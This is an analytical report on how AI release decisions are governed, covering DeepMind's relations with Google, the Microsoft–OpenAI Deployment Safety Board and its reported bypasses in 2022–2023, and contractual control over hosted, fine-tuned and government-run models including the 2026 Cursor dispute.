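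The talks continued until late April 2021, when DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended them, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). One of the founders' ideas had been a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Journal's sources were anonymous.

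Google told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense after Google had invested so much, according to *Deepmind google independence tensions negotiations wsj report*, a commentary on the Journal's story. The accounts that Hodson cites show that in 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. An independent DeepMind would have needed a new source of money, or Google would have had to keep funding a company it no longer controlled.

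The long negotiations also cast some doubt on the strength of the 2014 agreement, because founders with firm legal control of their most dangerous technology would have had less reason to spend years asking for a new structure. But the founders may have wanted protection for DeepMind's other work, which the agreement didn't cover. It is unclear whether the board announced in 2021 replaced the earlier one, or whether the 2014 agreement is still in force.

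In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. He later said that several Google teams had been building overlapping models with separate resources, according to The Times of India's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. The merger replaced two or three model-building efforts with one and gave DeepMind's researchers far more computing power. It also made a future separation harder, because the old DeepMind no longer had separate staff, models and computers.

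### How Google decides now

Google's main written policy on severe AI risks is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which dates from May 2024. Its capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The current version, 3.1, came out in April 2026 and added a second set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

Under the framework, staff first identify the ways a model could cause severe harm. They then assess how serious each risk would be without special safeguards, apply safeguards, and assess the risk that remains. The last step is a "risk acceptance determination", a decision on whether the remaining risk is low enough.

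An earlier version, from February 2025, made this last step a condition of release. For models with critical capabilities, staff would write a safety case, an argument that people outside the team could assess, to show that they had reduced severe risks to an acceptable level (Google DeepMind, 2025). General release could go ahead only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" approved the safety case. This is an approval right, but its strength is hard to judge without knowing who belongs to that body.

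Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind that approves the release of models. Google reviews the products built with those models separately, using central panels of experts and forums for particular kinds of product. For example, the Launch Review forum might approve a new Gemini model, and other reviewers would then examine a phone assistant that uses it. Google says these launch forums are complemented by an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board.

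The Launch Review forum can apparently stop a release as long as its superiors accept its decision. The head of Google DeepMind reports to Pichai, who is also Alphabet's chief executive and answers to its board. Under ordinary corporate rules, Pichai could overrule the forum, and the board could overrule him. OpenAI's SSC, by contrast, sits above the operating company.

An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new capability levels and the tougher security standard, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups or other non-state attackers. But it called the new governance section "thin" and criticised Google's reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Publishing the forum's membership would address part of this criticism, though outsiders would still learn about a refusal only if Google chose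 to disclose it.

### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Alphabet announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. He reports directly to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app, according to the staff email described in Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*.

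Google and Hassabis presented this as a change of focus. Pichai wrote that Hassabis could now give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI, and would still advise on models and research. Hassabis said he wanted to concentrate on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* reported that he had been moving away from the chief executive's duties for a year, so the change was less abrupt than it looked.

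Commercial pressure probably contributed to the restructuring. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) linked it to delayed models and the departure of prominent staff. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. A Google executive told Semafor that colleagues expected the change to speed up AI development.

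Staff in London were shocked, and some wondered whether Google would eventually phase Hassabis out, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). They also asked whether power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The Financial Times reported that it was, according to Insider.gr's *Google*, a summary in Greek. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Mountain View the previous year and worked there alongside Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

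It is unclear from Hassabis's title of chair whether he can still stop a model. The chair of an independent company leads the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, but the chair of a unit within a larger company has whatever powers the parent assigns. In his email, Pichai gives Hassabis an advisory role. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for developing Gemini and also runs the unit whose forum approves its release. If the forum's members report to him, they may find it hard to delay a model that he needs to deliver.

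A second change, reported later in August, affected safety staff more directly. Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. Some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to detect risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access.

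Access matters because many problems are easiest to fix before a model is finished. A reviewer who works beside the developers can hear about a strange test result the same afternoon and ask to see the model, while one in another department may not know about the result and may need permission to see the model. Earlier in 2026, two of Google's responsibility leaders described their approach as "fully embedded with our product development and research lifecycles" (AI Magazine, 2026).

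The effect on independence is harder to predict. The team no longer answers to the people who build the models, which could make it easier to criticise them. But its new managers have to maintain good relations with governments, so they may not welcome findings that would embarrass Google in front of a regulator. The argument for the move is that it improves coordination, because the same organisation can compare what Google tells governments with what its reviewers have found, and apply the lessons to products outside DeepMind.

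Both reports describe the plan and the fears about it, but neither covers what happened to the team after the move. The fears are plausible, but there is no good public evidence yet of a missed risk or a refused request for access. Agreed rights to see unfinished models and to take objections directly to Alphabet's directors would protect the team better than its place in the organisation chart.

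### Local or central authority?

People who build a model usually understand its weaknesses best. They know which tests gave odd results and which safeguards they rushed. A separate safety authority within the subsidiary can use this knowledge, and its members are under less pressure to meet the parent's sales targets. Tallinn made a broader argument for the 2014 ethics board when he told The Guardian that giving control of powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to produce the best possible world.

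However, local control is not necessarily independent oversight. If all three founders sat on the Ethics Board, they were overseeing technology they had spent their careers trying to build. DeepMind's record with hospital data was also mixed. When DeepMind still ran its own health work, Britain's information commissioner found that one of its partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patient data.

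A subsidiary's authority also covers only what it controls. Before 2023, a DeepMind veto would have had no effect on models that Google Brain built. Even now, a refusal at DeepMind protects the public only if no other part of Google can release the model. Google's central management, by contrast, can apply one decision to its search engine, cloud service and phones.

The parent also holds the money and the computers. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), the sale to Google gave DeepMind a rich parent while OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for funds. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend up to $185 billion in 2026, according to The Times of India. A company that can spend this much can also afford to delay a model, but it has a strong incentive not to, especially when investment is rising faster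 than income. By July 2026, this spending had pushed Google's free cash flow below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004, Semafor reported.

DeepMind's reviewers could have the right to refuse a release while Google's management kept the power to stop a model across the whole company. Conflict arises when management wants to release something the reviewers have refused. A local approval right is then useful only if the parent can't cancel it.

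### Can a parent bind itself?

A promise to a wholly owned subsidiary is weak because the parent controls both parties. If Google broke the 2014 agreement, DeepMind's directors would have to enforce it against the shareholder that could dismiss them. Google could also appoint directors who would agree to amend or end the contract. Writing the promise into the subsidiary's constitution would not help much. In English law, shareholders can change even a specially protected clause if they all agree, and DeepMind had only one shareholder.

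Hodson mentions only the two companies as parties to the agreement. It would be stronger if it also gave enforceable rights to someone outside the group, such as the founders personally or an independent trust. OpenAI's 2025 commitments to California's attorney general have this advantage, as did DeepMind's work with hospitals on a smaller scale, because a parent that changed its mind would have to deal with an outside party it couldn't dismiss.

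Even an enforceable veto can be bypassed if it covers only one company. A parent could respect a subsidiary's right to refuse a release, but then cut the subsidiary's budget, reassign its researchers and build a similar model in another division. To prevent this, the parent would also have to guarantee the subsidiary's funding and computing power, and extend the veto to equivalent work elsewhere in the group. That would be expensive, and few parents would agree to it after the purchase, when the founders have sold their shares and have much less to bargain with.

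Google may never have broken the 2014 agreement. If the reported terms gave the Ethics Board power only once DeepMind had built AGI, Google was free to end the independence talks, absorb DeepMind's staff and replace its chief executive. DeepMind was supposed to keep control of any AGI it built, but it might exist only as part of Google by the time anyone agreed that it had built one.

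## What happens when two companies must both approve a model?

Google could end DeepMind's bid for autonomy because it owned DeepMind. Microsoft and OpenAI both sell products built on OpenAI's models, but neither can give the other orders. In 2021 the two companies set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body that reviewed frontier models before release. The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors and from that board's safety committee, the SSC.

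Two disputes about the DSB later became public. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on Bing users in India before the DSB had cleared it. In 2023 OpenAI's executives disagreed about whether a newer model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, needed DSB review.

### How the joint review worked

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The process ran roughly as follows.

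1. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds in advance.
2. If a model reached a threshold, it needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which means putting it into another service, such as a search engine.
3. Staff at both companies prepared detailed evidence on the model's risks and how they had reduced them. This could include results from people who had tried to make the model misbehave and from outside evaluators.
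4. The DSB reviewed the model, which included exploring what it could do.
5. Microsoft ran its own safety review of the product that would contain the model.

The last step is useful because a model's safety depends partly on the product around it. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, ran on GPT-4. Microsoft gave it links to sources so that users could check its answers, added filters for harmful content, wrote standing instructions to guide its behaviour, and limited the number of exchanges in a conversation. A reviewer who saw only GPT-4 could not have judged whether these measures worked. The product review also gave Microsoft a second chance to stop a launch after the DSB had approved the model.

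Microsoft described a joint review before release, which implies that both companies had to agree, but it did not give a voting rule. It did not say whether one company's refusal was enough to block a release, who broke a deadlock, or what happened if someone skipped the review. It also did not publish the thresholds.

Microsoft wrote the paper in October 2023, about a year after the India test and shortly before GPT-4 Turbo came out. The DSB's process dates from 2021, but the companies may have changed its details before Microsoft wrote the paper. Microsoft said it was still refining the process and expected it to evolve.

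### The GPT-4 test in India

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Microsoft has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 there, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

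Most of the other details come from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, summarised the investigation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of the OpenAI chief executive's brief dismissal in November 2023, covers some of the same events. The table shows who reportedly knew about the test.

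| Person or group | What they reportedly knew | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It ran the test, without the DSB's clearance | Campbell's testimony; Microsoft's confirmation that it used GPT-4, reported by Madhyamam |
| OpenAI | Someone there knew enough to advise against the test | Press report (Madhyamam) |
| OpenAI's leaders | Nobody told them at the time | Press report (Madhyamam) |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | He did not mention the test at a board meeting; it is unclear when he learned of it | Press reports (Madhyamam; *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*) |
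| Tasha McCauley, OpenAI director | Someone told her informally after that meeting | Press report (Madhyamam) |

The second and third rows seem to conflict, because OpenAI could hardly have advised against a test it didn't know about. OpenAI staff may have told Microsoft they objected to the plan, but nobody told senior managers when Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, Altman may not have known about the test when he met the directors. If he did know, he withheld a breach of a safety process from the directors, who were responsible for overseeing him. The available accounts do not settle this.

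The exact date the directors found out is also unclear. Madhyamam does not date the meeting, but McCauley must have learned of the test before she left the board in November 2023. She heard about it by chance, not through a formal report. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the New Yorker journalists that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

### What Microsoft said about the test

Microsoft's public statements changed over time. Early in 2023, after users had complained about the new Bing's strange behaviour, a spokesperson said the company had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020 (Semafor, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*). The statement describes how the testing began, so it could be accurate even if Microsoft switched to GPT-4 in 2022.

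Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company afterwards confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article of April 2026. That date is second-hand and may be wrong, but it is clear enough that the denial came first. The reports do not show whether Shaw knew his denial was false. A large company's press office may not know which model an experimental service used, which would itself suggest poor record-keeping.

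Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing* (2023) states that the company worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release in March 2023. This shows that Microsoft could have given the model to Indian users in 2022, though it doesn't prove that they received it.

Fortune (2023) described a November 2022 conversation in which the chatbot, known as Sydney, "became rude" when a user in India named Gupta compared it to a robot. Microsoft did not comment on the conversation but referred the magazine to a post by Jordi Ribas, an executive in charge of search, who wrote that very long chats could confuse the model and affect its tone. The limit on conversation length that Microsoft later listed among Bing Chat's safeguards addresses this problem. Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4.

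### How much did the missed review matter?

Campbell testified that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". A rude chatbot can upset people, but the 2022 version of GPT-4 was unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe.

She argues that skipping reviews can become a habit. If a product team skips a review for a harmless test and no one involved faces consequences, the next team with a deadline will learn that it can skip the review too, and its model may be more dangerous. By the time a review is essential, employees may think of it as optional. Hilton's description of the response suggests that this risk was real, though neither he nor Campbell claimed that the India test led to a later breach.

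The two companies had agreed to a review before first release, and the users in India reportedly didn't know that they were trying GPT-4. One could argue in Microsoft's defense that a full review of every small experiment would slow useful work, and that testing a chatbot on a limited group is a cautious way to find its faults. Microsoft listed gradual release among its safeguards for Bing Chat. If the review was too slow for small tests, though, the companies could have agreed on a faster one.

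Campbell was a witness for Musk, who wanted to show that OpenAI had neglected its mission, but she played down the danger of the test, which did not help his case. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

### A shared rule without a lock

Microsoft could run the test because it already had the model, computers and Bing users it needed. Employees were supposed to get the DSB's approval first, but nothing in the system prevented them from going ahead without it.

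One technical barrier would be software that refuses to send Bing customers' questions to a model until an authorised person at each company has entered a digital approval. With this barrier, Microsoft's engineers could still have tested GPT-4 internally, but they would have needed OpenAI's approval to connect it to Bing users in India, unless they removed the barrier. Since Microsoft owned the servers, they might have been able to remove it, but they could not have done so by accident or because nobody had told them about the DSB.

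OpenAI also had limited options once the test was under way. It could complain, enforce whatever rights its contracts gave it, or hold back future models. The last two would have meant a dispute with the company that supplied most of its computing power and much of its money, so Microsoft may have had little reason to expect a severe response.

The India test was separate from the disagreement over the launch of the new Bing in February 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before that launch about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft has said that GPT-4 went through the DSB's process, and it also ran its own product review for Bing. The two companies could therefore have agreed that the model was safe enough to release while disagreeing about whether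 the product was ready, a decision the published process left to Microsoft.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

The second dispute was inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, said in a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026 that Altman had told her its legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the DSB. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati also testified that she sent the model to the DSB.

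The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which draws on The Verge's report of the deposition. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also named GPT-4 Turbo in court.

Murati had direct knowledge of both conversations and testified about them under oath. She now runs a competing AI company, and she had other complaints about Altman, including that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal, which makes it harder to attribute her testimony simply to a grudge.

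Murati's testimony is strong evidence that Altman's account of the legal advice differed from Kwon's, but weaker evidence of why. Altman might have misunderstood a lawyer's remark or repeated something a colleague had told him. Murati believed his statement was untrue, but she could not observe what he was thinking.

After Musk's lawyers cited Murati and other former colleagues against him at the trial, Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. This general defense doesn't address what he told Murati about the DSB.

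### Was the model released without review?

While questioning David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, Molo made the more serious accusation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The exchange took place on the eighth day of the trial, the court day before the testimony covered in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

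Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of the model and was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume. Piedmont Exedra reported that he had earned at least $300,000 from Musk's side for his work on the case. A lawyer's contention is not evidence either, and this one conflicts with Murati's testimony that she sent the model to the DSB, unless the DSB had not finished reviewing it when OpenAI released it.

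Murati's account is better evidence than Molo's contention because she witnessed the events. Most likely, Altman told her the model was exempt, she checked, and she then made sure the DSB received it. If so, the process worked only because one executive checked what the chief executive had told her.

### Who decides whether a review is needed?

Microsoft went ahead in India without a review that the companies had agreed on, whereas in the GPT-4 Turbo case the executives disagreed about whether the rule applied.

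A capability threshold allows this kind of disagreement, especially when a model updates one that the DSB has already seen. GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper to use than GPT-4 and could take in much longer texts. An executive who wanted to skip the review might argue that a cheaper version had no dangerous new abilities. A more cautious colleague might answer that someone could now paste in an entire computer program and ask the model to look for weaknesses. Both arguments are reasonable, and only testing could show which was right. They are hypothetical, since the published testimony does not give the reasons for the supposed exemption.

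It was also odd to treat the question as one for the legal department. A lawyer can determine whether a contract or company policy requires a review, but if the policy depends on what the model can do, the lawyer first needs the test results. Even if the lawyer concludes that no rule applies, the model may be dangerous enough to deserve a review.

The company could avoid much of this by sending every new version to the DSB and letting its members decide which ones need a full review. They might clear a minor update the same day. The executive who wants to release a model could not then exempt it. Murati's decision to send the model to the DSB had a similar effect. It was sensible given the uncertainty, because an unnecessary review usually does much less harm than a missed one.

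### What OpenAI's directors could do

The directors depended on Altman to tell them what the DSB had decided. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the director Helen Toner later learned that the DSB had given only one of the approvals the directors believed it had. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They could have avoided some of this uncertainty if the DSB had sent its decisions to them directly.

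Toner, Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, began to document Altman's conduct. Sutskever testified (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that the independent directors had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. The resulting report accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In November 2023, four directors voted unanimously to fire him. His handling of the DSB was one of several complaints, and it is impossible to tell how much it contributed to their decision.

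Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft announced it would offer jobs to all OpenAI employees, and hundreds of them said they would go. Piedmont Exedra reported that Sutskever voted to bring Altman back because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

The episode shows how much influence a partner can have without a formal vote. Microsoft had no seat on the board that fired Altman, but it had the money and computers to employ OpenAI's researchers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so moving there was a credible option for OpenAI's staff. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had wanted to protect his company's investment. The directors still had the legal right to refuse, but they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees.

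### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft's position in 2023 came from three agreements, signed in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Nadella testified that Microsoft invested $13 billion and provided cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers. In return, it received OpenAI's know-how, a share of its profits, payments for cloud services, and a licence to build and sell products with OpenAI's technology. The companies called the licence exclusive, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its technology itself.

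Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and in future it may place one for every ten OpenAI employees. These Microsoft employees could warn Microsoft about a safety problem long before a formal report arrived. They could also learn enough to help Microsoft develop or adapt models without OpenAI.

Another term let Microsoft take part in "major decisions" that affected its ability to commercialise the technology. Many safety decisions could affect that ability. If OpenAI decided to withdraw a model that Microsoft was selling to thousands of businesses, Microsoft could argue that it had a right to be involved. The testimony does not show whether the term gave Microsoft a right to be consulted or a right to refuse. A right to refuse would be alarming in an emergency, because OpenAI would need Microsoft's permission to restrict its own model.

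### The October 2025 agreement

The companies rewrote their agreement when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the original terms, Microsoft had no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, so OpenAI's nonprofit could, in principle, withhold its most powerful systems from its largest commercial partner. The new agreement removed this limit. The companies jointly announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

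The companies have not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection this phrase gives. It could mean that OpenAI may require filters and monitoring wherever Microsoft runs the model, or that each company applies the safeguards it considers appropriate. The difference would matter if OpenAI's SSC demanded a safeguard that Microsoft thought unnecessary.

The agreement also created an independent panel of experts, which must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI. This protects Microsoft against a premature declaration, which could otherwise end its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030.

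The expert panel answers a question that affects the companies' commercial rights, and it does not replace the DSB. Like DeepMind's reported Ethics Board, it has no role when a dangerous model falls short of AGI. The announcement gives the panel no authority to delay a release.

The companies announced a further amendment in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through other cloud companies. A joint review by Microsoft and OpenAI cannot bind those companies unless OpenAI writes similar terms into its contracts with them.

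### Does the DSB still operate?

It is not clear whether the DSB still meets. The witnesses at the 2026 trial described events from 2022 and 2023, and Microsoft's 2023 paper remains the most detailed account of the process. Both companies have since expanded their own safety procedures, so the DSB may matter less now, even if nobody formally abolished it.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft internally reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). It also carried out more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its term for applications with a higher potential for harm. Over 30% of these involved AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

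These numbers show that Microsoft routinely reviews products, but not how strict the reviews are, since they count products that passed easily as well as any that reviewers delayed or rejected. Microsoft completes ten reviews a day, so most are probably much less thorough than the joint examination of a new frontier model. The totals also include reviews of Microsoft's own products, so it's not possible to tell from them whether OpenAI still takes part in a shared decision.

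Microsoft has rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that its reviewers apply, to cover models, platforms and applications. It also updated its Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from the OpenAI policy of the same name, to address the risk of losing control of an AI system. Microsoft and OpenAI can therefore each assess a frontier model without a joint board.

Separate reviews let each company restrict its own products without waiting for the other, and a mistake by one group of reviewers might not affect the other. But the two companies can reach different decisions about the same model. If Microsoft rejected a model that OpenAI had approved, customers could still get it from OpenAI. If OpenAI restricted a model that Microsoft considered safe, whether Microsoft could still offer it would depend on the licence and on who controlled the running copies.

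## Who is responsible when a partner hosts, adapts or sells the model?

Microsoft could test GPT-4 on Bing users without the DSB's clearance because it had its own copy. Other organisations now run, adapt or resell frontier models, often connected to the developer only by a contract. If one of them misuses a model, the developer's options depend on whose computers run the model and what the contract says.

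### Four ways to run a model

The table shows who is usually responsible in each arrangement, though a contract can change this. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) has two rows because responsibility depends heavily on where the weights are held.

| Arrangement | Who sees misuse | Who operates the filters | Who can change the filters | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
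| The developer serves the model itself | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| A cloud company serves it | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, perhaps at the developer's request |
| A partner fine-tunes it on the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| A partner fine-tunes its own copy of the weights | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner |
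| A partner or government runs the weights in its own facility | That organisation | That organisation | That organisation | That organisation |

A developer that serves its own model has the most control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. When a partner has its own copy, only the training comes with the model, and the usage policy works only if the partner is willing to follow it.

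The developer can also withdraw a model from all its direct customers at once. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 and several other models on 11 December 2026. Any program that still requests one of them after that will get an error message, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Google planned instead to redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December. This keeps customers' software working, but on a model they may never have tested. These are routine retirements, though a developer could use the same methods in an emergency.

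A developer loses some of this control when a cloud company hosts its model. Amazon Bedrock, for example, gives Amazon's customers access to Claude and other companies' models. According to Amazon's documentation as of 2025, Amazon copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer does not see customers' prompts or the model's answers. Amazon looks for abuse with its own automated tools. This arrangement keeps customers' confidential information from the developer, but it also splits the evidence of misuse between the two companies. Someone planning a cyberattack could ask half of their questions through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's own service, and each company might see only questions that look harmless. Amazon may have agreed to different terms for newer models.

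The cloud company may also keep a model running after the developer has retired it. Anthropic set a tentative retirement date of 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own service, but Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for Claude models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The delay is harmless if the model is merely old. If Anthropic withdrew a model because it was dangerous, the hosting contracts would determine how quickly Amazon and Google had to withdraw it too, which can't be inferred from an ordinary retirement schedule.

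Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, such as writing in a bank's house style, can weaken its refusals even if nobody intends it. If the partner fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers, the developer can test the result and shut it down. OpenAI's fine-tuned models stop working on the same day as the model they are based on, so a partner can't keep using a withdrawn model by fine-tuning it.

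A partner that has a model's weights can keep its version for as long as it likes. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. After an investigation by two US House committees, Cursor said it would explore phasing out Chinese open models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees could pressure Cursor, but Moonshot had no technical way to stop Cursor from using the model. A company that substantially modifies a model can also take on legal duties of its own.

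The best-documented example of a government deployment is Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the US defence department began using in March 2025. The department used them through partners' cloud platforms, but Anthropic had as little access as if the department had run everything itself. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the software can't block a request or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't directly see how the department uses the models, and it has no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

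A military customer has good reason not to want a private company reading its secret prompts or shutting down a system during an operation. But this arrangement means only the customer can detect its own misuse.

### What a contract can require

Contracts can restore some of the control the developer loses when it hands over a model. The main tools are restrictions on use, required safeguards, access to monitoring data, audits, notice of incidents, suspension and termination.

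A restriction on use normally binds only the company that signed the contract. To bind that company's customers too, the developer has to require its partner to include the same restriction in its customer contracts. If a customer breaks the restriction, the developer may have no right to sue the customer and have to press the partner to act instead. A reseller that earns a lot from that customer may be slow to do so.

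Contracts need to define required safeguards more precisely than Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which uses the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails". A stronger clause would name the filter, the test it must pass and the deadline for installing updates. The developer would also need the right to change these details, because a filter that worked when the companies signed may fail against a new kind of attack.

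Access to monitoring data lets the developer check whether the restrictions and safeguards are working, but the developer does not have to see every conversation. A hospital could withhold patients' records from the developer but report how many requests the filter blocked and share a few examples with names removed. The contract should deal with access separately from monitoring, as Claude Gov's hidden risk scores show.

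In an audit, the developer or someone it appoints inspects the partner, usually by checking its records and systems. This can reveal that a partner turned off a filter without reporting it. Many organisations accept certification instead, in which the partner signs a statement that it has complied. In 2026, the defence department asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Certification is much cheaper than an audit, but it will not reveal a violation that the partner has missed.

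A duty to report incidents needs to specify what counts as an incident, when to report it and whom to call. Otherwise, a host might not report a failed attempt to steal the weights, even though the same thief could try another host the next day.

Suspension is often the most useful tool in an emergency because it lets the developer stop a service while it investigates. If the partner runs the model, the contract must require the partner to carry out the suspension, preferably within hours. The contract should also specify who can lift the suspension, because a partner that loses money every day has a strong reason to declare the problem solved.

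Terminating the contract ends the relationship, but the weights stay on the partner's computers until someone deletes them. Some contracts also allow termination when the partner gets a new owner. This protects a developer that trusted the original owners but knows little about the buyer or has reason to distrust it.

### The Cursor case

In 2026, OpenAI used a clause in its contract to supply Cursor with models, which gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. Cursor offered its users models from several developers, including OpenAI. SpaceX announced in June that it would buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase in August, according to the Reuters journalists Shah and Kalia.

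On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would follow its terms, for two reasons. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI, also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rules.

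OpenAI proposed to cut off access on 12 November and to give Cursor no new models before then. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, to give programmers time to adjust. This was reasonable for a commercial dispute, but it meant that SpaceX would keep the existing models for eleven weeks after OpenAI had said it did not trust the company with them. A developer facing an immediate danger would also need a right to suspend access.

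The cutoff would also have been incomplete. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys (passwords that connect a customer's software to a developer's service), according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). This may not have been a serious safety gap, because each programmer would have become OpenAI's direct customer, and OpenAI could have banned anyone who broke its terms.

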